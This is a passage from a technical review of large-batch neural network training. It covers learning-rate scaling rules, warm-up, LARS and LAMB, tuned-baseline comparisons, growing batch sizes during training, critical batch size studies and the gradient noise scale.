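Goyal and colleagues studied that question by training ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, which fall into 1,000 classes. Every run lasted 90 epochs, whatever its batch size, so a run with batches of 8,192 made about 14,000 updates, a thirty-second of the roughly 450,000 made with batches of 256.

Their main tool was the linear scaling rule: when the batch size is multiplied by k, multiply the learning rate by k too. To see where it comes from, let gⱼ(w) be the average gradient of the j-th small batch at weights w. After k small steps the weights are

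wₜ₊ₖ = wₜ − η · [g₀(wₜ) + g₁(wₜ₊₁) + … + gₖ₋₁(wₜ₊ₖ₋₁)]

One step on the same examples, combined into a single batch and with learning rate η′, gives

w′ₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (η′/k) · [g₀(wₜ) + g₁(wₜ) + … + gₖ₋₁(wₜ)]

The small steps recompute the gradient as the weights move, while the large step computes every gradient at the starting weights. If the gradients hardly change over k small steps, the two brackets are nearly equal, and the two results agree only when η′ = kη. Goyal and colleagues call the assumption that the gradients hardly change a strong one. It clearly fails early in training, when the network is changing quickly, and it must also fail once k is large enough.

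The linear rule also preserves the noise over the same number of examples. The noise from k small steps adds up to a covariance of k·η²Σ/B, and a single step with batch kB and learning rate kη has the same covariance, (kη)²Σ/(kB). Under the square-root rule, one large step has only the noise of one small step. The square-root rule therefore preserves the noise per update, while the linear rule preserves the noise and the average distance moved per epoch. This fits the budgets the two teams used, since Hoffer and colleagues ended up comparing equal numbers of updates and Goyal and colleagues equal numbers of epochs. The linear rule keeps η/B constant, and researchers often call this ratio the temperature because it sets the strength of gradient noise when learning rates are small.

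Alex Krizhevsky, who trained the original AlexNet, had already used the rule in 2014, but error rose by about one percentage point when he raised the batch size from 128 to 1,024. Reaching 8,192 without losing accuracy required further changes.

### Warm-up and training in one hour

The linear rule turns a learning rate of 0.1 at a batch size of 256 into 3.2 at 8,192. Starting at 3.2 is a bad idea, because the rule's assumption does not hold at the start. Goyal and colleagues used gradual warm-up: the rate starts at 0.1 and rises by the same small amount at every step until it reaches 3.2 after five epochs. They compared this with no warm-up, and with an older method that holds the rate at 0.1 for five epochs and then jumps. They also tried other learning rates. The errors are averages over five runs:

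| Batch size | Learning rate | Warm-up | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | none | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | gradual | 23.74% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | none | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | constant, then a jump | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 (square-root rule) | gradual | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 (unchanged) | not needed | 41.67% |

With the linear rule and gradual warm-up, the error differed from the small batch's by 0.14 points, about as much as it varied between runs. When only the batch size changed (last row), the error rose by 18 points, so a comparison at a fixed learning rate can be very misleading.

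Without warm-up, the large batch gave a validation error about 1.2 points higher than the small batch, and a training error about 2.1 points higher. The model did worse on new images because it had learned the training images less well. With gradual warm-up, the large-batch and small-batch training curves matched closely from about the twentieth epoch onwards.

Two details of the network helped. Goyal and colleagues normalised images in groups of 32, one group per processor, in effect using ghost batch normalisation. They also initialised the learned scale in each block's last normalisation layer to zero, so that each block at first passed its input through unchanged. This initialisation lowered the error from 24.11% to 23.74% at a batch size of 8,192, and from 23.84% to 23.60% at 256.

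The large-batch models were just as useful for other tasks. When Goyal and colleagues used them as the starting point for an object detector, its average precision was 35.8, compared with 35.9 for the small-batch models. They concluded that, "at least on ImageNet", the main issue with large batches was "optimization difficulty" rather than poor generalisation.

The ImageNet result cannot rule out a difference in test accuracy between small-batch and large-batch models that fit the training set equally well, because ResNet-50 does not come close to fitting ImageNet in so few epochs. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) measured a training accuracy of about 79% on this task with batches of 32,768. When a model is still far from fitting its data, better optimisation should improve both training and test accuracy. The networks that Keskar and colleagues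 trained got nearly all their training images right, and the large-batch ones still did worse on test images. Hoffer and colleagues also report that the linear rule worked less well for them on CIFAR-10.

The recipe stopped working soon after a batch size of 8,192, and at 16,384 the error was 24.79%. *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives the accuracy of Goyal's recipe as 72.4% at 32,768 and 66.0% at 65,536, or errors of 27.6% and 34.0%. At still larger sizes training diverged. The training curves were also worse from 16,384 upwards, so optimisation was again at least part of the problem. More data did not obviously help, since Goyal and colleagues found that error began to rise at a similar batch size on a version of ImageNet with about five times as many images.

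A badly chosen learning rate also did more harm with large batches. At a batch size of 256, halving the rate raised the error by 0.3 points and doubling it raised the error by 0.1. At 8,192, the increases were 0.5 and 0.3 points. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (He, Xue and colleagues, 2021) cites other evidence that the range of learning rates that give stable training narrows as the batch grows.

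### Batches of 32,000

Akiba, Suzuki and Fukuda (2017), in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, trained the same network faster still, finishing 90 epochs in 15 minutes with batches of 32,768 on 1,024 graphics processors. At that batch size, 90 epochs take only about 3,500 updates. Like Goyal's team, they found that the main difficulty came at the start of training.

To solve this, Akiba and colleagues started with RMSprop, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, and then moved gradually to ordinary SGD with momentum. A sudden switch had a severe effect on training. They also used half the learning rate given by the linear rule for the first 40 epochs. With so few updates, the running averages that batch normalisation keeps for use after training were inaccurate, so they instead used statistics from the most recent batch, averaged over all the processors.

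The model reached 74.9% accuracy, 2.5 points higher than Goyal's recipe at the same batch size but 1.4 points lower than that recipe with small batches. Yang You and colleagues objected that the paper gave no small-batch result for its own system, which makes it hard to tell how much the large batch reduced accuracy.

### LARS: a separate learning rate for each layer

The linear rule failed at a much smaller batch size on AlexNet, an older and shallower image network. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (You, Gitman and Ginsburg, 2017) reports 58.8% accuracy with batches of 512 and a learning rate of 0.02. At 4,096 the linear rule calls for a rate of 0.16, but training collapsed at 0.07 even with warm-up. The best accuracy was 53.1% at 4,096 and 44.8% at 8,192.

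The network itself caused part of the drop in accuracy. When they replaced its old normalisation layers with batch normalisation, it could be trained at much higher learning rates, and the loss of accuracy at a batch size of 8,192 shrank to 2.2 points. They then compared training and test loss and found that the gap between the two was about the same for small and large batches, but that the large-batch model had not learned the training data as well.

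They traced the remaining instability to differences between layers. After one step of training, the norm (vector length) of the weights in AlexNet's first layer was 5.76 times that of their gradient. In one of the later layers, the ratio was 1,345. With a single learning rate of 0.3, one step would change the first layer's weights by about 5% and the later layer's by about 0.02%. A rate that is safe for the first layer is therefore far too low for the later one.

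Their method, layer-wise adaptive rate scaling (LARS), gives each layer its own rate. Before momentum, the step for a layer with weights w and gradient g is

γ · τ · ‖w‖ / (‖g‖ + β‖w‖) · (g + βw)

Here γ is the overall learning rate, τ is a constant called the trust coefficient, β is the weight decay, and ‖·‖ is the norm. If weight decay is small, the step has length γτ‖w‖ whatever the size of the gradient. In their run with batches of 8,192, γ peaked at 14 and τ was 0.001, so each layer moved by at most about 1.4% of its size per step, before momentum.

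With LARS, AlexNet with batch normalisation reached 60.1% accuracy at a batch size of 8,192, against 60.2% at 512. At 32,768 it reached 57.8% in 100 epochs and 59.9% in 200. The 200-epoch run came within 0.3 points of the small batch's accuracy with about 7,800 updates, compared with 250,000 for the small batch. Doubling the epochs takes much less computation than equalising the updates. This agrees with Hoffer and colleagues that large batches benefit from more updates, but shows that they can need far fewer than small batches do.

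You and colleagues then ran LARS on much larger machines. Their comparison of ResNet-50 accuracies after 90 epochs includes Goyal's results:

| Method | 256 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule and warm-up | 76.3% | 76.2% | 75.2% | 72.4% | 66.0% |
| LARS and warm-up | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.4% | 73.2% |

The LARS results start lower because those runs used weaker data augmentation, so the useful comparison is how far accuracy falls along each row. With LARS, accuracy stayed level up to a batch size of 32,768. The fastest 90-epoch run took 20 minutes on 2,048 Intel processors.

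By 2019, others had cut the time much further. You, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning*, credit a Google team with training ResNet-50 in 2.2 minutes using LARS and batches of 32,768, and they cite a paper by Yamazaki and colleagues whose title gives a time of 74.7 seconds. These records reflect chips and networks as much as training methods, but they show that batches of tens of thousands of images could save a great deal of time on this task without ruining the model.

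LARS still needed warm-up, although its inventors presented it as a different approach to the same problem. Their own large-batch runs used two to five epochs of warm-up. *Revisiting LARS for Large Batch Training Generalization of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that without warm-up, LARS tends to converge slowly or diverge early in training.

### LAMB and language models

LARS did badly on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers in this area usually judge BERT by its F1 score, which measures how much its answers to a set of reading questions overlap with the correct ones. The original model scored 90.4. With LARS, the score fell to 89.6 at a batch size of 16,384, and training diverged at 32,768.

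Yang You and colleagues therefore applied the same idea to Adam, the usual method for training language models, and called the result LAMB. For each layer, LAMB computes Adam's proposed step and adds weight decay. It then rescales the result to length 1 and multiplies it by the learning rate and by the norm of the layer's weights, which is kept between a lower and an upper bound. Adam still adjusts each weight separately, but how far the layer moves overall depends on the size of its weights.

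BERT's standard training took a million steps with batches of 512, or 81 hours on 16 of Google's TPU chips. With LAMB and batches of 32,768, it took 15,625 steps and 101 minutes on 1,024 chips, and the F1 score was 91.5. Using batches of 65,536 for the first nine-tenths of training cut the time to 76 minutes and lowered the score to 90.6. Raising the batch size in that first stage to 131,072 gave no further speedup. LAMB was not retuned for each batch size. The learning rate followed the square-root rule, and the share of steps spent on warm-up grew in proportion to the batch size, from 1/320 at 512 to a fifth at 32,768.

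They also reported that Adam with weight decay performed worse. Even after tuning, it scored 88.1 at a batch size of 16,384, and they could not get a reasonable result from it with the larger mixed batches.

### Tuned standard methods do as well

Nado and colleagues doubted that the layer-wise scaling was responsible for these successes. LARS had become the standard method in MLPerf, a competition to train models as fast as possible, but the rules of its ResNet-50 contest allowed only LARS or SGD with momentum. Entrants were competing on the speed of their computer systems and had little reason to look for a better optimiser. Nobody had published a serious attempt to match LARS with an ordinary optimiser.

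They tried it with Nesterov momentum, a common variant of momentum, at a batch size of 32,768. The target was 75.9% validation accuracy within 2,512 steps. Over 50 runs each, LARS and Nesterov momentum both had a median accuracy of 75.97%. LARS reached the target in 35 runs and Nesterov momentum in 34.

Reaching that result took a lot of tuning. Some details of the published LARS program turned out to matter for both methods. For example, it left the batch-normalisation parameters and some others out of the weight penalty and did not apply LARS to them. It also computed normalisation statistics over virtual batches of 64, which Nado and colleagues kept. The two methods also worked best with different warm-up shapes. LARS did better when the learning rate rose linearly, and Nesterov momentum did better when the rate rose slowly at first and then faster, so each would have looked worse with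 the other's schedule.

For BERT they simply tuned Adam more carefully:

| Batch size | Steps | LAMB, F1 score | Adam, F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 15,625 | 91.48 | 91.58 |
| 65,536, then 32,768 | 8,599 | 90.58 | 91.04 |
| 65,536 | 7,818 | not reported | 90.46 |

They suspected that two flaws in the original BERT program had worsened Adam's results in the earlier comparison. The program left out a standard correction for the first steps, when Adam's running averages are still close to their starting value of zero. An error in the schedule also made the learning rate jump at the end of warm-up. More than 3,000 copies of the program on GitHub contained the faulty schedule.

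Nado and colleagues also trained on ImageNet at a batch size of 32,768 for 6,000 steps instead of 2,512, with a simple learning-rate schedule and little tuning. Nesterov momentum reached 76.7%, LARS 76.9% and Adam up to 76.4%. LAMB reached only 27.3% when applied to every parameter, but 76.3% when Adam handled the biases and normalisation parameters. The researchers concluded that large batches are not inherently unstable, and that tuning is difficult because the number of steps is tightly limited, as it is under an epoch budget.

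This is strong evidence against the original case for LARS and LAMB, because it comes from the same tasks that were used to make that case. The choice of optimiser may still matter at large batch sizes. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tuned five optimisers separately at each batch size and trained language models on 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP gave the lowest loss at batch sizes from 128,000 to one million tokens, but came third at two million, where Shampoo was best. The differences in loss were small, at about 0.02.

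### Raising the batch size instead of lowering the learning rate

The remedies so far keep the batch size fixed throughout a run. Keskar and colleagues had suggested starting with small batches and switching to large ones later. In *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017) found a simple way to do this, which is to increase the batch size during training instead of lowering the learning rate.

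Most training schedules lower the learning rate during training, which lets the weights settle. Dividing the learning rate by ten divides the temperature η/B by ten, and so does multiplying the batch size by ten. The average movement per epoch is also about the same in both cases, because the larger batch takes a tenth as many steps, each ten times as large. *AdaBatch* (2017) makes a similar argument for a batch that grows on a fixed schedule.

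Goyal's schedule divides the learning rate by ten after epochs 30, 60 and 80. With a starting batch of 256, the 90 epochs take 450,000 updates. Multiplying the batch size by ten at those points instead would reduce the total to roughly 166,000, with 150,000, 15,000, 1,000 and about 50 updates in the four stages. Almost all of these come from the first stage. Smith and colleagues shortened training further by raising the initial learning rate and batch size together, as the linear rule prescribes.

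"Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size" reports that increasing the batch size during training usually gave the same learning curves as lowering the learning rate, on both training and test data. This held for plain SGD, two forms of momentum and Adam. The method trained ResNet-50 to 76.1% validation accuracy on ImageNet in under 30 minutes without any new tuning. Increasing the momentum along with the batch size reduced the number of updates further but tended to lower test accuracy slightly.

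This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that test accuracy depends only on the number of updates, since these runs made far fewer updates and did just as well. It fits better with the view that the noise level and the distance travelled per epoch both matter. It also agrees with the warm-start experiment of 2016, in which large batches did no harm after enough small-batch training. Growing the batch also has some theoretical support. *Increasing Both Batch Size and Learning Rate Accelerates Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) proves that SGD with a growing batch converges at a rate of 1/√T after T steps, even with a constant learning rate. Its analysis of a fixed batch size does not give this guarantee.

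### Which remedies are still in use

Warm-up has lasted best and is now routine in training language models at any batch size. Growing the batch during training is also common for these models, as in the run that Tao and colleagues described.

Practitioners still use the square-root and linear rules to choose a first learning rate for a new batch size. Most of the published rules for Adam that Dang and colleagues list follow the square root. But for Muon, a newer optimiser, they found that no single rule they tested was best for both language and image models.

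LARS and LAMB are no longer prominent. Neither is among the five optimisers in that comparison, and *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers for language models, presents LARS mainly as an influence on later methods. Ghost batch normalisation is still used wherever image networks compute their normalisation statistics separately on each processor. Most language models do not need it, because they normalise each example by itself. Lengthening the schedule until large and small batches make equal numbers of updates is still useful as an experiment, but it does not help anyone finish training sooner.

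## The case that speed is the limit, measured in training steps

Researchers who call speed the real problem with large batches have made two different claims. Goyal and colleagues claimed that large batches are hard to optimise within a fixed number of epochs. All their runs lasted 90 epochs, and the network learned less when the batch size exceeded about 8,000. Golmant, Feinberg and colleagues claimed in *On the Computational Inefficiency of Large Batch Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) that beyond some batch size, extra processors no longer shorten training at all, even on ideal hardware. They considered this a more pressing problem than the generalisation gap, because test error cannot fall quickly if training error falls slowly.

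These limits can lie at very different batch sizes. Suppose a run needs 10,000 steps with batches of 1,000 examples, and doubling the batch size reduces this to 7,000 steps. The larger-batch run then processes 14 million examples instead of 10 million. An epoch budget of 10 million examples would stop it after 5,000 steps, and it would look worse than the smaller-batch run, even though with enough processors it would reach the same result 30% sooner. An epoch budget can show where larger batches start to need more computation, but finding where they stop saving time requires training with every batch size until it reaches the same result.

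### Counting steps to a fixed result

In a very large study, Shallue and colleagues at Google chose a target error on held-out data for each network and data set, then counted the training steps until a run first reached it. They call this count the steps to result. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the target was a validation error of at most 25%.

The study trained 168,160 models on seven image and text datasets, which ranged from 45,000 images to about 26 billion sentences. It used six families of network, with plain SGD and two forms of momentum as optimisers. There were 35 workloads, each a combination of network, dataset and optimiser. The study tested each workload at several batch sizes, for a total of 454 combinations of workload and batch size, with an average of about 370 models per combination.

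Most of those models were trained for tuning. For each batch size, the team ran a separate search for the best learning rate and momentum, and for the best schedule if the learning rate fell during training. A search usually continued until 100 settings had trained without diverging, and the team kept the setting that reached the goal in the fewest steps. If the best setting lay near the edge of the search range, or if none reached the goal, they searched again over a new range. They argue that without this tuning, they could not have separated the effect of batch size from the effect of a learning rate that happened to suit one size.

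The choice of goal is somewhat arbitrary, so they checked how much it mattered. A slightly stricter or looser goal changed the number of steps but hardly moved where the curves bend. Counting the steps to a given training error also gave almost the same curves. This is some evidence that large batches are not especially weak on new data, since the two sets of curves would have differed if large batches had fitted the training set but failed on held-out examples.

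### The three ranges

The curve had the same shape for every workload. At small batch sizes, doubling the batch halves the steps to result, which the team calls perfect scaling. On ideal hardware, training then takes half the time with no extra computation. At larger sizes, doubling the batch cuts the steps by less than half, so training is still faster but uses more computation in total. Eventually the number of steps stops falling, and a larger batch only adds computation.

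Perfect scaling ended at a batch size of 16 for some workloads and only at 8,192 for others, and the largest useful batch ranged from about 512 to 65,536. Shallue and Dahl (2019) report in *Measuring the Limits of Data Parallel Training for Neural Networks* that ResNet-8, a small image network, gained nothing on CIFAR-10 from batches larger than 1,024, whereas ResNet-50 on ImageNet was still gaining at 65,536. A machine built to process 65,536 images at once would therefore speed up ResNet-50 but be mostly wasted on ResNet-8.

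In every workload Shallue and colleagues tested, larger batches reached the same held-out error as smaller ones in the same number of steps or fewer, although ResNet-50 needed extra regularisation to do so at the largest batch sizes. This is their main evidence against the view that larger batches inherently produce worse models.

### What moves the limits

The usable batch size depended heavily on the network. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 could use much larger batches than VGG-11, an older design without batch normalisation. On LM1B, a collection of news sentences, the Transformer could use much larger batches than the LSTM, which it has largely replaced in language models.

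Network size had no consistent effect. Narrower Transformers could use larger batches than wider ones, but width made no difference for a small convolutional network on MNIST. Other researchers had suggested that wider networks work better with large batches, but their theory covered only linear networks and those with a single hidden layer.

The data mattered less, and a larger data set did not reliably allow larger batches. Common Crawl, a collection of web text, has about 850 times as many sentences as LM1B, but the Transformer scaled slightly better on LM1B. Perfect scaling ended at a smaller batch size when Shallue and colleagues trained on a random half of ImageNet, but not when they trained on all the images from half of the classes, which was about the same number of images. Golmant and colleagues cut two image collections to a half and a quarter of their size and found that the speedup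 levelled off at the same batch size each time. Both studies are evidence against an earlier conjecture that the largest workable batch grows in proportion to the size of the data set.

Momentum had a clearer effect. It saved no steps at batch sizes where plain SGD scaled perfectly, but it saved many at larger sizes because it extended the range of perfect scaling. The limit therefore depends partly on the optimiser, and Shallue and colleagues suggested that other optimisers might raise it further.

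Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), including Shallue and Dahl, then tested this in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* They applied the same measure to Adam and to K-FAC, which uses an estimate of the loss's curvature to choose each step. K-FAC had the largest critical batch size in every case they tried, and Adam generally scaled further than SGD with momentum. Unlike momentum, both could also save steps at small batch sizes, though not in every case. But *Inefficiency of K-FAC for Large Batch Size Training* (2019) found that K-FAC scaled no better than SGD on the workloads and batch sizes tested there. Those experiments allowed 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128 and another 100 for each doubling, so a batch size of 1,024 had 400 epochs but half as many steps as a batch size of 128.

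The optimiser still matters for recent language models. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), Essential AI compared Muon with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. It trained models with 500 million weights at 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, and measured how long each took to reach a target loss on 8 to 128 chips. Muon gave a better trade-off between time and number of chips. In larger models, AdamW needed more tokens than Muon to reach the same loss, and the ratio of AdamW's tokens to Muon's did not shrink as the batch grew. Muon therefore kept its advantage even at batch sizes where further increases had become less efficient for both methods.

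### The case for very small batches

In *Revisiting Small Batch Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Masters and Luschi (2018) argued for batches far smaller than the usual 256. They worked at Graphcore, a chip company, and suggested reconsidering chip designs that work well only with large batches.

Masters and Luschi start their argument from the comparison behind the linear scaling rule, between many small steps and one large step on the same examples. They call the large step's gradients stale, because the weights are not updated between them, and regard this as the drawback of computing them in parallel.

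They trained several networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using the same number of epochs and trying a wide range of learning rates at every batch size. They used plain SGD without momentum, because the best momentum depends on the batch size and would have complicated the comparison. The best test accuracy on CIFAR generally came from batches of 32 or fewer, and often from batches of 2 to 8. On ImageNet it came from batches of 16 to 64. In the most extreme case, a 32-layer ResNet without batch normalisation failed to train on CIFAR-10 at every batch size from 16 to 2,048, but learned with batches of 2, 4 and 8.

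Small batches also worked with a wider range of learning rates. On CIFAR-10, a 32-layer ResNet with batch normalisation had a clear best ratio of learning rate to batch size, but training at that ratio succeeded only with batches of 16 or fewer. Masters and Luschi suggest that larger batches failed because, at a fixed ratio, the variance of each update grows with batch size. The stability limit of 2/λ on the learning rate would have a similar effect, because the learning rate also grows with batch size.

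Shallue and colleagues repeated part of this work, using ResNet-8 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10. With plain SGD, perfect scaling ended at a batch size of 16, consistent with the decline Masters and Luschi saw above that size. With Nesterov momentum, it continued to 256, so much of the apparent advantage of tiny batches came from the choice of optimiser. This does not explain why Masters and Luschi's own ResNets did best with batches of 2 and 4, since perfect scaling up to 16 implies that all sizes up to 16 should do about equally well for the same number of epochs.

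More recent work also supports very small batches. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 million weights on 600 million tokens, using batches of 1 to 4,096 pieces of text. They tuned four optimisers at each size, and all four did best at a batch size of 1, where even plain SGD was competitive.

Other researchers had found that very small batches did badly with Adam. Marek and colleagues reran one such experiment and traced the result to a setting that controls how quickly old gradients lose weight in Adam's running average of squared gradients. With the common value of 0.95, a gradient's weight halves in about 13.5 steps. That is roughly 6,900 pieces of text at a batch size of 512, but only 13 or 14 at a batch size of one. Raising the value to 0.9999 at a batch size of one brings the half-life back to about 6,900 pieces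 of text. Incomplete tuning can therefore make small batches, as well as large ones, look bad.

### Fixed scaling rules and irregular curves

Golmant and colleagues described the same three ranges at about the same time as Shallue and colleagues, but did much less tuning. They chose a learning rate that worked well at a small batch size, then left it unchanged for larger batches or raised it by the square-root or linear rule. Their tasks included classifying images, labelling the parts of street scenes and predicting text.

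They also gave every batch size the same number of epochs, so their largest batches made very few updates. These are their test accuracies for a 34-layer ResNet after 200 epochs on CIFAR-10:

| Batch size | Updates | Unchanged learning rate | Linear rule with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 312,600 | 93.58% | 93.58% |
| 512 | 19,600 | 91.91% | 92.90% |
| 2,048 | 5,000 | 90.63% | 92.17% |
| 4,096 | 2,600 | 89.92% | 87.15% |
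| 8,192 | 1,400 | 86.93% | 13.00% |
| 32,768 | 400 | 70.01% | 10.96% |

The linear rule helped up to a batch size of 2,048. From 8,192 upwards, training diverged and the network did little better than guessing among ten classes. With an unchanged learning rate, accuracy fell steadily as the batch grew, but training with the largest batch lasted only 400 updates, so the drop is hard to attribute to batch size itself. Hoffer and colleagues had closed the gap for a similar network at 4,096, partly by using as many updates as in small-batch training. Golmant and colleagues tried longer training and report that it often failed to improve final test accuracy, so the number of updates may not explain the whole drop.

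Their speed curves were irregular too. In one analysis of this ResNet, each doubling of the batch size halved the number of steps, up to a batch size of about 2,048. In another, which used a different target loss, this held only up to around 128, and by 1,024 larger batches no longer reduced the number of steps. The text model could not match its small-batch result at batch sizes above about 32, and the street-scene model could not do so above about 64.

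Shallue and colleagues noted that the three ranges in Golmant's experiments appeared mainly in training error, and not for every combination of network and data or every error goal. They thought the fixed learning-rate rules were probably the cause. Their own regular curves support this explanation, but it remains an inference because they did not rerun Golmant's experiments with full tuning.

### How budgets and tuning explain the disagreement

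The main studies differed both in how they set the learning rate and in how long they trained:

| Study | Learning rate for larger batches | Length of training | Finding about large batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keskar and colleagues | Unchanged | Until the loss stopped improving | Worse on test data |
| Hoffer and colleagues | Square-root rule | Equal updates in the final comparison | About as good |
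| Goyal and colleagues | Linear rule with warm-up | 90 epochs | As good up to 8,192 |
| Masters and Luschi | Searched at each size, without momentum | Equal epochs | Worse than batches of 32 or fewer on CIFAR |
| Golmant and colleagues | Unchanged or set by a rule | Equal epochs | Worse, and eventually no faster |
| Shallue and colleagues | Searched at each size, with momentum | Until a run reached the goal | As good, but eventually no faster |

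With a fixed number of epochs, a large batch can match a small one only while perfect scaling lasts. The results of Goyal and colleagues and of Masters and Luschi are compatible because each team found roughly where perfect scaling ended for its own network, data and optimiser. Shallue and colleagues found that it ended at batch sizes ranging from 16 to 8,192, which includes both results.

Shallue and colleagues also showed that the choice of training budget alone can determine whether larger or smaller batches do better. They trained a small image network on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, and two sizes of Transformer on LM1B, then used the same runs to find the lowest validation error each batch size had reached within various limits on steps or epochs. Larger batches did better when steps were limited, and smaller batches did better when epochs were limited.

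The budget also affects how hard tuning is. As the batch grew, fewer combinations of learning rate and momentum got the Transformer to the target within one epoch, but more did so within 25,000 steps. Large batches can therefore seem very sensitive to these settings in a study that limits epochs, but not in one that limits steps.

No simple rule could replace the tuning. The best learning rate usually rose with the batch size, but often followed neither the linear nor the square-root rule. For some workloads, it fell at the largest batch sizes. Dang and colleagues recently tested 216 combinations of scaling rules on a language model trained with Muon. At batch sizes of one million tokens or more, both rules they had derived from theory did worse than leaving the settings unchanged.

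Not every earlier result fits this account. Shallue and colleagues cite 2015 experiments in which Thomas Breuel tried a range of learning rates and momentum values on MNIST. Batch size made no difference for LSTMs, but larger batches did worse for fully connected and convolutional networks. The runs may have been too short for each batch size to reach its best result, but nobody has shown that this was the reason. Shallue and colleagues say only that their results "at least partially" reconcile the literature.

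### What the experiments could not settle

In their paper's summary, they report no evidence that larger batches degrade performance on new data. Elsewhere they write more carefully that they found no evidence that increasing the batch size "necessarily degrades model quality", and that large batches may need additional regularisation. Smith and colleagues, who challenged the conclusion in 2020, knew of no earlier study that had found a generalisation gap at equal steps after proper tuning.

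The more careful wording fits the evidence better, because steps to result measures when a run first reaches the goal, not how much further it could have improved. If two batch sizes both reached 25% error, one might later improve to 23% and the other only to 24%, but the steps-to-result curves would not show that difference. The team compared final quality directly only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, where any differences were tiny. The Transformer's error was still falling when the time ran out.

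Shallue and colleagues list several other weaknesses in their study. They chose the search ranges by hand, and these may have suited some batch sizes better than others. They were least sure of their tuning where the learning rate followed a schedule, as it did for the ResNets and VGG-11. They usually measured validation error more often in runs with small batches, which gave those runs more chances of a lucky reading. Large batches were more likely to miss the goal in the first search and get a second one, which gave them an advantage too.

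The curves also show only the best run at each batch size. If one setting out of 100 reached the goal, that batch size looks as good as one where all 100 did. Someone who can try only a few settings may therefore get much worse results from a large batch than the curves suggest.

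## Why the time saved by larger batches runs out

Shallue and colleagues showed that the number of training steps needed stops falling once batches are large enough, but their measurements do not explain why. At about the same time, McCandlish and colleagues calculated how far a single step can lower the loss when its gradient is noisy. Averaging over more examples makes the gradient more accurate, which allows a longer step. But even a perfect gradient gives the slope only at the current weights. The slope changes as the weights move, so a step can be too long no matter how large the batch is.

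### The gain from one step

Let g be the gradient of one batch, G the gradient over all the data, and H the Hessian. After a short step with learning rate η, the loss is approximately

L(w − ηg) ≈ L(w) − η·Gᵀg + ½η²·gᵀHg

The term with Gᵀg is the fall in loss from moving downhill, and the term with gᵀHg is the effect of curvature, which usually raises the loss. The batch gradient has mean G and covariance Σ/B, so the average change in loss over all possible batches is

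−η|G|² + ½η²·[GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B]

Here |G| is the length of the gradient, and tr(HΣ) adds up the noise variance in all directions, weighting each by its curvature. Noise does not change the downhill term on average, but it makes the curvature term larger. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives the best learning rate and the largest average fall in loss:

η_best = η_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

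largest fall = (largest fall without noise) / (1 + B_noise/B)

B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

η_max is the best learning rate for a noiseless gradient, |G|²/(GᵀHG). B_noise is the gradient noise scale, which has the same units as a batch size.

Suppose B_noise is 1,000. A batch of 100 then achieves 9% of the fall in loss that a noiseless gradient would, and a batch of 200 achieves 17%, so doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. A batch of 1,000 achieves 50%. A batch of 10,000 achieves 91%, and doubling it to 20,000 adds only four percentage points.

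The best learning rate follows the same curve. It rises in proportion to the batch size at first, as in the linear scaling rule, and then levels off. McCandlish and colleagues saw this pattern with plain SGD and momentum. With Adam, whose steps already lengthen when the noise shrinks, the best rate rose more slowly, in proportion to the batch size raised to a power between 0.5 and 1, before levelling off.

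### Measuring the noise scale

The full formula contains the Hessian, which makes it expensive to compute. If the curvature were equal in all directions, H would cancel out and leave

B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

This is the total variance of one example's gradient divided by the squared length of the true gradient. The weight in the earlier example has a slope of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1 between examples, which gives 0.1²/0.01² = 100. At a batch size of 100, the noise is as large as the slope.

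A real network's loss curves far more in some directions than in others, so the assumption is wrong. But McCandlish and colleagues found that the two versions typically differed only by a small constant factor, and they mostly used the simple one.

They estimated it from gradients at two batch sizes. The average squared length of a batch gradient is |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, because noise makes the gradient longer. Two batch sizes therefore give two equations with two unknowns:

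tr(Σ) ≈ (|g_small|² − |g_big|²) / (1/B_small − 1/B_big)

|G|² ≈ (B_big·|g_big|² − B_small·|g_small|²) / (B_big − B_small)

If the squared length of the estimated gradient averages 11 for batches of 100 and 2 for batches of 1,000, then tr(Σ) is 9/0.009 = 1,000 and |G|² is (2,000 − 1,100)/900 = 1. The noise scale is the ratio tr(Σ)/|G|², which is 1,000.

Data-parallel training provides both measurements with little extra computation, because each processor's own gradient comes from a small batch and the average over all processors comes from a big one. Single measurements are very noisy, so the two estimates must be averaged separately over many batches before one is divided by the other. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), which applied the method to language models, used batches of 1 and 64 and averaged over 4,096 of them.

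### The trade-off between steps and examples

A step with batch size B makes 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of the progress of a noiseless step. Matching one noiseless step therefore takes 1 + B_noise/B steps, which process B + B_noise examples. Adding this up over a whole run gives

S = S_min · (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min · (1 + B/B_crit)

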